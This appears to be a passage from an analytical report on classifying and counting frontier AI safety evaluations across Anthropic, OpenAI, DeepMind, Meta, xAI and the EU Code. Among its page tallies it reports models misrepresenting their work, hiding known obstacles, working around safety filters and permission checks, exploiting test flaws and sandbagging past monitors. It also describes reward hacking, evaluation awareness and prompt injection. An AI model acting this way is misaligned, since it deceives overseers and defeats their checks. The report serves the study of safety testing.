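The right reading of "autonomy" in an Anthropic document therefore depends on its date:

- Under version 1, it usually means replication and belongs in the autonomy domain.
- Under version 2, it usually means AI research or long software tasks, which also belong in the autonomy domain.
- Under version 3, material on sabotage or misalignment goes into misalignment propensity, and material on automated research goes into autonomy.

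The other headings changed less. By April 2026, Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview had a chemical and biological section instead of the CBRN section in earlier cards, and a separate chapter on cyber. Persuasion had returned by September 2026, under the name "harmful manipulation" in the card for Mythos 5.1.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with critical capability levels in four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development. The framework defined autonomy narrowly, setting the threshold at a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. OpenAI's model autonomy category at the time also included AI research, which DeepMind treated separately.

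The second version, in February 2025, dropped autonomy as a separate domain and widened biosecurity to CBRN. It also added misalignment, under the heading of deceptive alignment, the danger that a model will deliberately undermine human control while appearing cooperative. DeepMind set two levels of "instrumental reasoning" for this risk. Both depend on whether a model has enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control, so they measure an ability even though the risk is misalignment.

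DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the third version of its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. DeepMind defined the concern as a model that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also expanded its approach to misalignment, including the risks from models that could speed up AI research. The two companies' headings changed in opposite directions, but the headings alone don't show which company was doing more testing.

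Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, had two domains: cybersecurity, and chemical and biological risks. Its successor, which Meta published with Muse Spark in April 2026, added loss of control. Meta's tests in that domain measure both autonomous abilities and hazardous tendencies, so each one has to be assigned to a domain separately.

xAI released a draft framework in February 2025 and a fuller version in August 2025. Both divide risks into malicious use, which includes biological, chemical and cyber threats, and loss of control. To measure loss of control, xAI chose a benchmark called MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict its own beliefs. At xAI, then, an honesty test provides evidence about a severe risk, whereas another developer might report the same test as a matter of everyday reliability.

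### The four risks in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has made the headings more alike. The European Commission published the final text in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. For the most capable models, signatories must always assess four risks:

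- CBRN: helping someone to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or causing an accident
- cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical systems
- harmful manipulation: distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of control: people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably

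Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, so the four are a minimum, and a developer might test for more.

The Code's categories match those in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and Anthropic's list of the areas in which outside groups tested Mythos Preview. Anthropic's list probably matches because Anthropic signed the Code. Common categories help regulators compare developers, but they make it harder to count tests by the six domains used here. CBRN combines the biological and chemical domains with radiological and nuclear risks, which are outside the six, and loss of control combines autonomy with misalignment propensity.

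OpenAI's middle tier for loss of control combines two kinds of example. A model at this level reliably completes complex software projects, which is a matter of autonomy. It can also insert hidden flaws that survive expert review, and exploit gaps in monitoring if it has an incentive to do so. A statement that a model is in the middle tier would therefore not show which tests led to that conclusion.

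If a card describes the individual tests, whoever is counting can assign each one to a domain. If it gives only the heading, as with the outside testing of Mythos Preview, the entry should go in an extra column for "autonomy or misalignment, not specified". Splitting it equally between the two domains would imply a precision the card doesn't support. A general reference to CBRN testing needs a similar column.

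### The category table

The table assigns the main headings to the six domains. Dates show when each heading first appeared in a framework, unless the cell refers to a card or report. The last column covers both the EU Code (July 2025) and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026), because they have the same four headings.

| Domain | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | EU Code and OpenAI's second framework |
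|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | CBRN (Dec 2023); biological and chemical (Apr 2025) | Misuse (Sep 2023); CBRN (Oct 2024); chemical and biological (2026 cards) | Biosecurity (May 2024); CBRN (Feb 2025) | Chemical and biological (Feb 2025) | Malicious use (Feb 2025) | CBRN |
| Chemical | As for biological, but only for named chemical tests | As for biological, but only for named chemical tests | CBRN (Feb 2025) | Chemical and biological (Feb 2025) | Malicious use (Feb 2025) | CBRN |
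| Cyber | Cybersecurity (Dec 2023) | Misuse (Sep 2023); under investigation (Oct 2024); own chapter (2026 cards) | Cybersecurity (May 2024) | Cybersecurity (Feb 2025) | Malicious use (Feb 2025) | Cyber offence |
| Autonomy | Model autonomy (Dec 2023); AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy, autonomous replication (Apr 2025) | Autonomous replication (Sep 2023); AI research and development (Oct 2024) | Autonomy (May 2024 to Feb 2025); machine learning research (May 2024) | Part of loss of control (Apr 2026) | Part of loss of control (Feb 2025) | Part of loss of control |
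| Persuasion | Persuasion (Dec 2023 to Apr 2025) | Harmful manipulation (2026 cards) | Harmful manipulation (Sep 2025) | None | None | Harmful manipulation |
| Misalignment propensity | Deception, under persuasion (Dec 2023); sandbagging, undermining safeguards (Apr 2025) | First autonomy threat model (2026 risk reports) | Deceptive alignment (Feb 2025) | Part of loss of control (Apr 2026) | Part of loss of control (Feb 2025) | Part of loss of control |

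"None" means only that the framework has no such category. A developer may still run the tests and report them elsewhere, as xAI did with its persuasion test. A framework can also list a risk before the developer has settled on a way to test for it, as OpenAI's did with manipulation.

Many alignment tests don't fall under any framework heading. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, for example, covers alignment and monitorability in chapters separate from the one on the Preparedness Framework. Counting only the framework chapter would miss most of the card's material on misalignment, so the table has to apply to the whole card.

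### Rules for the hard cases

Some tests fit more than one row. The most reliable approach is to classify a test by the behaviour that testers score, regardless of its setting or the chapter it appears in. If a test yields separate scores for two behaviours, each score can count as an evaluation in its own domain. The pages describing the test should count only once, under the main result, unless the second behaviour has its own subsection.

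**Reward hacking** means getting a high score without achieving what the task was meant to achieve, for instance by altering the code that does the grading. It belongs under misalignment propensity even when it happens during a cyber or research test. The GPT-6 Astra card describes a test in which OpenAI gave the model difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and planted a honeypot, an illicit opportunity meant to tempt it. OpenAI rightly put this test in the alignment chapter, because it measures whether the model declines to exploit the honeypot. A score for solving the same problems would belong in the cyber domain.

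The same rule covers tests for what OpenAI calls metagaming, where a model reasons about how testers will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI distinguishes this from "oversight gaming", where the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result. Tests for either behavior count as misalignment tests. OpenAI renamed and revised this part of the card six days after publication, so anyone counting tests should record the card's version as well as the heading.

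**Sandbagging** is harder to classify because testers can check either whether a model underperforms without being told to, which is a propensity evaluation, or whether monitors detect it when the model is told to underperform, which is a capability evaluation. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected in adversarial tests that pushed it to evade its monitors, but this does not show that Astra tends to sandbag.

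Both kinds of test should go into the misalignment domain, but the second should carry a "capability" label and have its own subtotal. DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness need the same treatment. Tests of how well monitors work in ordinary conditions should carry a "safeguard" label. These labels matter because, under the page rule, Astra's monitorability chapter has 28 pages and its alignment chapter has 23, so including monitorability more than doubles the misalignment total. Lines in a biology section that merely mention a check for sandbagging should stay in the biological domain.

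**Honesty** tests count as misalignment tests if they measure whether a model misrepresents something it has reason to know. Simple factual errors fall outside the six domains. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in the Astra card, which has a chapter on hallucinations and puts tests of deception towards users, including one with a broken search tool, in the alignment chapter. According to the card's summary, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. This counts as a misalignment finding because the models knew about the obstacles. xAI's MASK results also belong under misalignment. A test counts as persuasion, however, if testers instruct a model to lie to win someone over and score whether it succeeds.

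**AI research ability** always goes into the autonomy domain, whether the heading is self-improvement, machine learning research, automated research or loss of control. The form of the evidence doesn't matter, so Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 belongs there as much as an automated benchmark does. Sabotage tests are the exception. They count as misalignment because they measure the model's conduct. Examples are the UK AI Security Institute's test of whether Mythos 5 would compromise safety research, and the simulation in which OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks and looked for misbehaviour. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that is little evidence of how well either model can do research.

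**Prompt injection** is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, to make it do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI reports tests for it under robustness in both the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards. These tests should normally go into a separate column for safety tests outside the six domains. A model that falls for an injection is obeying the wrong person, which is a security weakness, not evidence of aims of its own. It is misaligned in the broad sense that it acts against its user's wishes, but an attacker prompted the behaviour. Counting these tests under misalignment would make a developer that worked hard on browser security appear to have done more testing for scheming or sabotage.

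Some results in the robustness chapter still count toward the six domains, however. The Astra card also reports how often the model refused a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on biological, cyber and violent topics. The biological and cyber results count as safeguard tests in their own domains, and only the results on violence go into the separate column. Injection tests should be treated the same way. If the hidden instructions ask for help with a cyberattack, for example, and the developer reports those results separately, they should count as a safeguard test in the cyber domain.

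## Counting Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's system cards have detailed tables of contents, which makes the page rule easy to apply. Misalignment takes up more pages than any other domain in each of the six cards counted below. The alignment chapter grew from 30 pages for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 119 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Less than three months later, the chapter for the 5.1 versions was 49 pages. The page count for chemical and biological testing changed much less, from 16 in May 2025 to between 13 and 16 in the 2026 cards.

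### The cards before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published Claude 2's card in July 2023, two months before the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The card dealt mainly with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and had no chapters on severe risks. Claude 3's card, from March 2024, was the first to report tests under the policy. The tests covered biology, cyber and autonomous replication.

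The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, published in February 2025, had sections on CBRN, autonomy and cyber. It also had short sections on misalignment, including one on the model's tendency to write code just to pass tests. Anthropic later said that this was the first model for which it tested snapshots throughout training, and that people given the model had shown some uplift on proxy CBRN tasks.

None of these cards had a chapter like the alignment assessment that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That month is a better starting point for a page count than 2023, because a count from 2023 would make the new chapter look like a sudden increase in testing, although some of the work had begun earlier.

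### Pages by domain

| Card | Date | Total pages | Chemical and biological | Autonomy | Cyber | Alignment chapter | Misalignment elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 123 | 16 | 12 | 6 | 30 | 13 |
| Opus 4.1 (addendum) | Aug 2025 | 22 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 147 | 25, shared with autonomy | See left | 14 | 65 | 9 |
| Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | 245 | 13 | 14 | 7 | 91 | 0 |
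| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Jun 2026 | 319 | 16 | 17 | 12 | 119 | 5 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Sep 2026 | At least 210 | 16 | 9 | 14 | 49 | 3 |

The 2025 figures for chemical and biological testing cover whole CBRN sections. The last column covers reward hacking for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, reward hacking and honesty for Sonnet 4.5, and updates on alignment risk for the two latest cards. Persuasion has no column because tests of influence campaigns take up only one or two pages in each of the 2026 cards.

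Two of the Opus 4 figures differ from the Future of Life Institute's. The institute counts 122 pages in the card, but the card's last section starts on page 123. The institute also counts seven pages for cyber, while the count here is six. The last cyber test, Cybench, starts on page 122, but the page rule excludes that page from the cyber count because the next section starts there too.

The 25 pages on framework evaluations for Sonnet 4.5 are harder to use because the split between CBRN and autonomy is unknown. If the proportions were the same as in the Opus 4 card, CBRN would have about 14 pages, level with cyber, and autonomy about 11. This is only an estimate, but misalignment has by far the most pages under any split.

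Misalignment's lead over the next domain was widest in mid-2026. The alignment chapter was about twice as long as the CBRN section for Opus 4, seven times as long as the autonomy section for Mythos 5, and three times as long as the chemical and biological section for Mythos 5.1. The order of the other domains was less stable. The autonomy section was slightly longer than the chemical and biological section in April and June 2026, but by September it was shorter than both the chemical and biological section and the cyber section.

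Shares of the whole card look flatter, partly because the cards now contain much more besides risk testing. Their length rose from 123 pages for Opus 4 to about 150 for Opus 4.5, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5*, and to 212 for Opus 4.6, according to the summary *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026). All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* gives 232 pages for that model, and the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives 319 for the June card. The June card's 56-page chapter on general capabilities, such as coding and finance, has no counterpart in the Opus 4 card.

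The alignment chapter made up 24% of the Opus 4 card and 37% of both the Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 cards. Most of this increase comes from a change in how the chapters were divided, since the Opus 4 card had a separate chapter on reward hacking, and including it raises that card's share to 35%. In the Mythos 5.1 card, the alignment chapter's share is at most 23%.

The size of a release also affects how much testing its card reports. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 says the company's policy required full testing only for a "notably more capable" model, meaning one with either at least four times the effective computing power on automated tests in risky domains or six months of accumulated improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Anthropic voluntarily ran a smaller set of automated tests. The addendum's two pages on CBRN are therefore not evidence that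 the company had lost interest in biology.

The same caution applies to several 2026 releases. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the company's capability frontier, and reached similar conclusions about Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Their cards are not closely comparable to those for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, each of which was the most capable model Anthropic had trained at the time.

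### Tests added and dropped

The next table lists the main evaluations in four of the cards. The 2026 figures for misalignment are approximate. They include each test with its own heading in the alignment chapter but leave out transcript reviews, studies of the model's internals and tests of factual errors.

| Domain | Opus 4 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Ten biology tests: one uplift trial, two rounds of expert red teaming, seven automated tests | Seven tests, including two uplift trials and RNA design | Human-run tests, automated tests on known weapons, RNA design, virus-shell prediction | Same groups of tests as Mythos 5 |
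| Autonomy | Ten tests: two on coding and data, six AI research tasks, a second research suite, a staff survey | Research tasks, staff survey, capability trend, outside testing | Research tasks, capability trend, measures of research speed, outside testing | CoBench, other measures of research speed, capability trend, outside testing |
| Cyber capability | Six sets of hacking challenges, Cybench | Cybench, CyberGym, Firefox 147, outside testing | CyberGym, Firefox 147, ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, AISI testing | Firefox 147, ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, ExploitGym |
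| Misalignment | 16 topics, a behavioural audit, reward hacking tests | About 18 tests | About 27 tests | About 10 tests |

Anthropic's biology tests have moved towards harder questions. Anthropic dropped several automated tests between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, mostly because models had saturated them. It now separates help with known weapons (CB-1) from help with new ones (CB-2). Coverage of automated CB-2 tests grew from two pages in the Mythos Preview card, all on the RNA design benchmark, to seven in the Mythos 5 card and eight in the Mythos 5.1 card. For Mythos 5, Anthropic added a test about the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The section as a whole hardly grew, so its total page count doesn't show this change.

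Almost all the **cyber** tests are new. Of the seven evaluations in the Opus 4 card, only Cybench was still in the Mythos Preview card, and it was gone by Mythos 5. CyberGym, in which models reproduce known flaws in real software, appeared in two of the cards in the table before ExploitGym replaced it in September 2026.

The cyber chapter doubled from seven pages in the Mythos Preview card to 14 in the Mythos 5.1 card, but the part on what the model can do took six pages in both, and seven in the Mythos 5 card. The extra pages are almost all about safeguards. The Mythos 5 card has four pages on attempts to break them, including a public bug bounty and tests by AISI. The Mythos 5.1 card has seven pages on safeguards, three on what they cover and four on how robust they are. This fits how Anthropic released the models. It kept Mythos Preview from the public, but opened Fable 5 to everyone and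 relied on filters to block dangerous cyber work.

The type of evidence has changed most for **autonomy**. For Opus 4, Anthropic relied mainly on set research tasks. As models reached top scores on these tasks, it turned to evidence about its own research. The Mythos 5 card has six pages of examples in which the model fell short of human researchers, and two pages of examples of staff using it. It also tracks the model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, to see whether progress is speeding up. The Mythos 5.1 card has no section for set research tasks.

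Some of this material is hard to classify. In one example, Mythos 5 said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. These cases are evidence about honesty, but Anthropic uses them to argue that the model cannot yet replace its engineers, so the pages count as autonomy.

Autonomy takes up few pages in the cards, but Anthropic's judgement about it is one of the most disputed. Anthropic's threshold is AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic concluded that the model did not meet this threshold, but was less confident than for any earlier model. In the Opus 5.5 card, it reported no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly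 as much as 3. Mowshowitz cites that estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

### What fills the alignment pages

The Opus 4 card organises its alignment chapter by finding, with sections on topics such as blackmail, sandbagging and sycophancy. The 2026 cards organise theirs more by method, so their pages are easier to compare. This table splits the alignment chapters into seven kinds of material.

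| Material | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction and summary | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Automated behavioural audit | 12 | 21 | 18 |
| Pilot use and training review | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Outside tests | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Tests of particular behaviours | 15 | 30 | 5 |
| Model internals and awareness of being tested | 32 | 34 | 4 |
| Sandbagging, evading safeguards and monitorability | 12 | 21 | 8 |
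| Total | 91 | 119 | 49 |

In the automated behavioural audit, one AI model invents situations and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another. The addendum for Opus 4.1 describes an early version, in which Anthropic started with instructions for 290 scenarios, such as giving the model a chance to modify its own safeguards. An auditor built on Claude Opus 4 ran four simulated conversations per scenario with each of three models, for a total of 1,160 conversations per model, and each conversation lasted 24 to 64 turns. The auditor then scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on eight criteria, including deception, self-preservation and cooperation with misuse.

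Opus 4.1 cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4 and otherwise behaved much the same. Anthropic warned readers not to rely on the absolute scores, which depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. Comparisons between models on the same scenarios are more informative.

The audit has grown since the Opus 4 card, which gave it three pages of its own and also reported its findings elsewhere in the chapter. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that by September 2026 Anthropic was using roughly 2,000 scenarios for Claude Opus 5.5. That is about seven times as many as for Opus 4.1, if "scenario" means the same thing in both cases.

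The audit also covers cooperation with misuse, which belongs with safeguard tests rather than misalignment. The Mythos 5 card has four pages on this and on overall harmful behaviour, and the Mythos 5.1 card has three. The chapters also include tests of factual errors, which are outside the six domains and take up about five pages in the Mythos 5 card and about one in the Mythos 5.1 card. Without all of these pages, misalignment has about 110 pages in the Mythos 5 card and 45 in the Mythos 5.1 card, still far more than any other domain.

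The purpose of reviewing training transcripts is to find bad behaviour the model may have learned while being rewarded for completing tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Mythos Preview describes two stages. Before training, Anthropic checks the practice tasks for loopholes that would reward cheating. During training, it monitors the model's behaviour. The first stage caught many faulty tasks but missed some, which Anthropic then used in training.

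Anthropic also monitors how its staff use a model before release. For Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching other agents with permission checks disabled. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. This evidence comes from real work rather than a simulated audit, but it includes only behaviour that the monitoring caught.

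Reward hacking has moved between sections of the system cards more than any other topic. It had its own chapter for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, but by February 2026 Anthropic had put it within the alignment assessment for Opus 4.6. One test gives the model coding tasks made impossible by a missing file or a bug, then checks whether the model admits it can't solve them or fakes a solution. The Mythos Preview card has six pages on reward hacking and training data, while the Mythos 5 card has no separate heading for reward hacking.

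Behavioural tests can mislead because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Studies of model internals address this by looking for patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognising a test, even when the model doesn't mention it. Researchers can also suppress those patterns and rerun the test. If the model then behaves worse, the earlier results overstated how well it behaves. The Mythos Preview card has four pages on such experiments and the Mythos 5 card has five. The Mythos 5.1 card has no separate heading for them.

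That gap matters because models increasingly seem to notice when they are being tested. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used an AI judge to score how strongly internal evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of audit transcripts scored in the upper range, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post argues that the system card gives little idea of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model look better or worse. More pages on how often awareness occurs would not answer that objection.

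The last row of the table includes capability evaluations. In SHADE-Arena, for example, a model has to complete a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one without a monitor noticing. The chapter's coverage of evading safeguards has stayed about the same length, at seven pages for Mythos Preview and eight for each of its successors. These pages should be labeled "capability" within the misalignment domain.

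Outside testers get little space. The Mythos 5 card has two pages on alignment tests by AISI and one on tests by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses. Another three pages cover AISI's findings on whether a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. These six pages make up 5% of the chapter. The Mythos 5.1 chapter has only one page specifically on outside work. It describes an incident in which the model exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated it low severity.

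### The shorter chapter in September 2026

The alignment chapter is 70 pages shorter in the Mythos 5.1 system card than in the Mythos 5 card. Most of the cut came from specialised work. The material on model internals and awareness of being tested shrank by 30 pages, and tests of particular behaviours by 25. The section on the audit, Anthropic's broadest test, shrank by only three pages.

The number of tests with their own heading also fell, from about 27 to 10, so tighter writing cannot be the whole explanation. Tests without a heading in the later card include those for whether the model lies about its identity, whether it investigates problems lazily, and how it reasons about decision theory. Anthropic may still have run some of them.

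There are other plausible reasons for the cut. Mythos 5.1 was an update to a model that Anthropic had documented at length in June, and a long risk report had come out in August. Anthropic also released at least nine cards between 7 April and 9 November 2026, including one for Opus 5 less than six weeks before the card for Mythos 5.1. It could have done more alignment testing over the year as a whole even if the chapter in each card was shorter.

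Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company had broadened its alignment tests for the model to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. This suggests that the cut was not the start of a retreat from alignment testing. A count of evaluations could easily miss the changes because they add to the work within existing headings.

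Outside testing of Opus 5.5 also covered autonomy. METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not assess the model's alignment or Anthropic's compliance with its own thresholds, so its work on this release belongs entirely in the autonomy column.

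The 5.2 versions came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The section numbers in Mowshowitz's commentary show that the card keeps the same broad order, with biological risk in section 2.2, an alignment risk update in 2.4, cyber in chapter 3 and alignment in chapter 6. Reward hacking and impossible tasks have their own headings again. Other sections cover escapes from test environments, publishing harmful content to public software registries, and whether the model tries to stop training from changing its goals.

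The section on evasive abilities has at least nine subsections in the 5.2 card, up from four in the 5.1 card. One of the nine, on whether a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, was also in the 5.1 card. Much of the alignment chapter therefore seems to have expanded again after September. This is evidence about the range of tests, but not about their share of pages, because section numbers don't show length.

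### Testing reported in risk reports

Since 2025, Anthropic has published some of its evidence on misalignment outside the system cards. The first such publication was a pilot report on the state of risk in summer 2025. Anthropic showed METR and an internal stress-testing team the passages it had removed from the public version and asked them whether the redactions were appropriate. It then committed, in the Opus 4.5 card, to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5.

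| Document | Date | Pages | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 53 | Misalignment |
| Risk Report | February 2026 | At least 102 | Misalignment, automated research, chemical and biological weapons |
| Alignment Risk Update for Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 60 | Misalignment |
| Risk Report | August 2026 | 186 | Misalignment, automated research, chemical and biological weapons |

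The length of the sabotage report comes from SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives the length of the August report and says Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months.

Anthropic has since put shorter updates back into the cards. The alignment risk update for Mythos Preview was a separate document, but the updates for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 are sections of their cards, five and three pages long. These sections explain how the new model changes the analysis in the latest risk report. Someone who counted only cards would date the first update to June 2026, two months after Anthropic published a much longer one.

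Adding a whole risk report to a card's total would exaggerate the testing, since much of the text is argument. In the update for Mythos Preview, about 20 pages cover training checks, abilities such as keeping secrets, and the alignment assessment, and some of these pages summarise results already in the card. Another 12 cover monitoring and security, and 11 discuss ways a misaligned model could cause harm, such as hiding flaws in code to help a future model.

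For Mythos Preview, misalignment comes first whichever choice is made. It has 91 pages in the card alone, about 111 with the evidence sections of the risk update, and about 151 with the whole update. Autonomy is second with 14 pages. Cyber has seven pages in the card, plus a separate blog post on the model's hacking abilities. Even without the risk update, the post would have to equal at least 85 pages for cyber to pass misalignment.

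Counting pages in the risk reports could change the order of the other domains. In the Mythos 5.1 card, chemical and biological risk has 16 pages, cyber has 14 and autonomy has 9. The August report, published 18 days earlier, has a chapter on automated research but does not treat cyber as one of its main threats. Six relevant pages in that chapter would move autonomy ahead of cyber. Chemical and biological risk is unlikely to take first place, because it would need at least 37 more pages than misalignment in the same report, and misalignment is the threat that Anthropic analyzes in the most detail.

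The two general risk reports each cover several models, so they can't just be added to the totals for individual cards. Adding the August report to both the Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 totals would count 186 pages twice. It is safer to give each report its own row, dated by publication, and to test the ranking with and without it. The August report also discusses a model more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic had not released. A count limited to the system cards published by then would omit the testing of that model.

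## Counting OpenAI's system cards

Misalignment gets the most pages by a wide margin in Anthropic's system cards, but its lead in OpenAI's depends on whether monitorability is counted. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning and checking its actions. The GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, has 11 pages each on biological and chemical testing, cyber testing and AI self-improvement. It has 12 on misalignment, or 20 with monitorability. The GPT-6 Astra card, from two months later, has 23 pages on misalignment, or 51 with monitorability.

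Those cards give each risk its own heading. OpenAI's first card followed a different plan.

### From expert red teaming to a scorecard

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Their fields included cybersecurity, biological risk, international security and AI alignment. GPT-4's 60-page system card covers twelve areas of concern, including hallucinations, hateful content, privacy, disinformation, weapons, cybersecurity and economic effects. Much of the evidence consists of examples that pair a harmful answer from an early version of the model with a safer one from the version OpenAI released.

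The Preparedness Framework did not exist yet, so the experts had no thresholds to test against. Most of their work on severe risks was open-ended probing without a fixed set of tasks or a score, and almost none of it counts as a distinct evaluation under the counting rule. The clearest exception is the autonomy testing by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. It tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and found them ineffective. A table giving GPT-4 one evaluation for autonomy and none for biology would follow the rule but misrepresent the work, because biosecurity experts did examine the model. It is better to describe this card in words and start the count later.

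By 2024, OpenAI was rating models on a scorecard with the four categories of its first Preparedness Framework. Each rating was low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. The purpose of testing was now to show which level a model had reached.

The August 2024 card for GPT-4o shows how modest the results were at the time. With ten attempts at each hacking challenge, the model solved 19% of the high-school-level challenges, none of the college-level ones and 1% of the professional-level ones. OpenAI rated the biological risk as low after measuring how much the model helped experts and novices answer questions relevant to creating a biological threat. It wrote the questions and grading rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that had worked on dangerous pathogens for national security clients.

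The scorecard makes these cards easy to sort by domain, but it had no category for misalignment. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, tested o1 for scheming in late 2024, and OpenAI reported the results in the card but outside the scorecard. A count based only on the four rated categories would therefore show no testing for misalignment.

### Framework versions and ratings

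| Card | Date | Framework version | Biological and chemical | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | None | No rating | No rating | No rating |
| GPT-4o | Aug 2024 | Dec 2023 | Low | Low | Low |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | Dec 2023 | Medium | Low | Low |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | Apr 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Apr 2025 | High | Below High | Below High |
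| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | Apr 2025 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 | Jul 2026 | Apr 2025 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | Apr 2025 | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | Apr 2025 | High | Critical | High |

The autonomy column gives the rating for model autonomy in 2024 and for AI self-improvement from 2025. Persuasion, which OpenAI rated medium for both 2024 models, has no column because the current framework has no such category.

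OpenAI published the o3 and o4-mini card one day after it replaced the framework. The new version has only two levels, High and Critical, so a model with very little ability and one just short of High are now both rated "below High". The move from "low" or "medium" to "below High" is a change of scale, not evidence that the models' abilities changed. Cyber coverage grew from seven pages in the o3 and o4-mini card to 11 in the GPT-5.6 card, but its share of the card fell from 22% to about 14%.

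Cards also differ in how many models they cover. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI treated the reasoning model as High capability in biology as a precaution. The GPT-5.6 card covers Sol, Terra and Luna, three models in descending order of capability. OpenAI ran some tests on all three and others only on Sol, so dividing the card's page count by the number of models would be misleading.

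Misalignment tests were scattered before 2026. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, includes deception among its "baseline" safety evaluations, in the same chapter as jailbreaks and health advice. For GPT-5.4, in March 2026, OpenAI reported deception next to disallowed content. It measured both on prompts representative of ordinary use, and the measurements included whether the model asked for unnecessary confirmations. By July, the GPT-5.6 card had an alignment chapter. Searching only for alignment chapters would therefore miss earlier tests of much the same behaviour.

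The trend should exclude the card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained further for biology. OpenAI left out evaluation results for abilities outside biology because it considered those abilities comparable to GPT-5.5's. Including the card would make it seem that OpenAI had shifted its testing sharply towards biology for one release.

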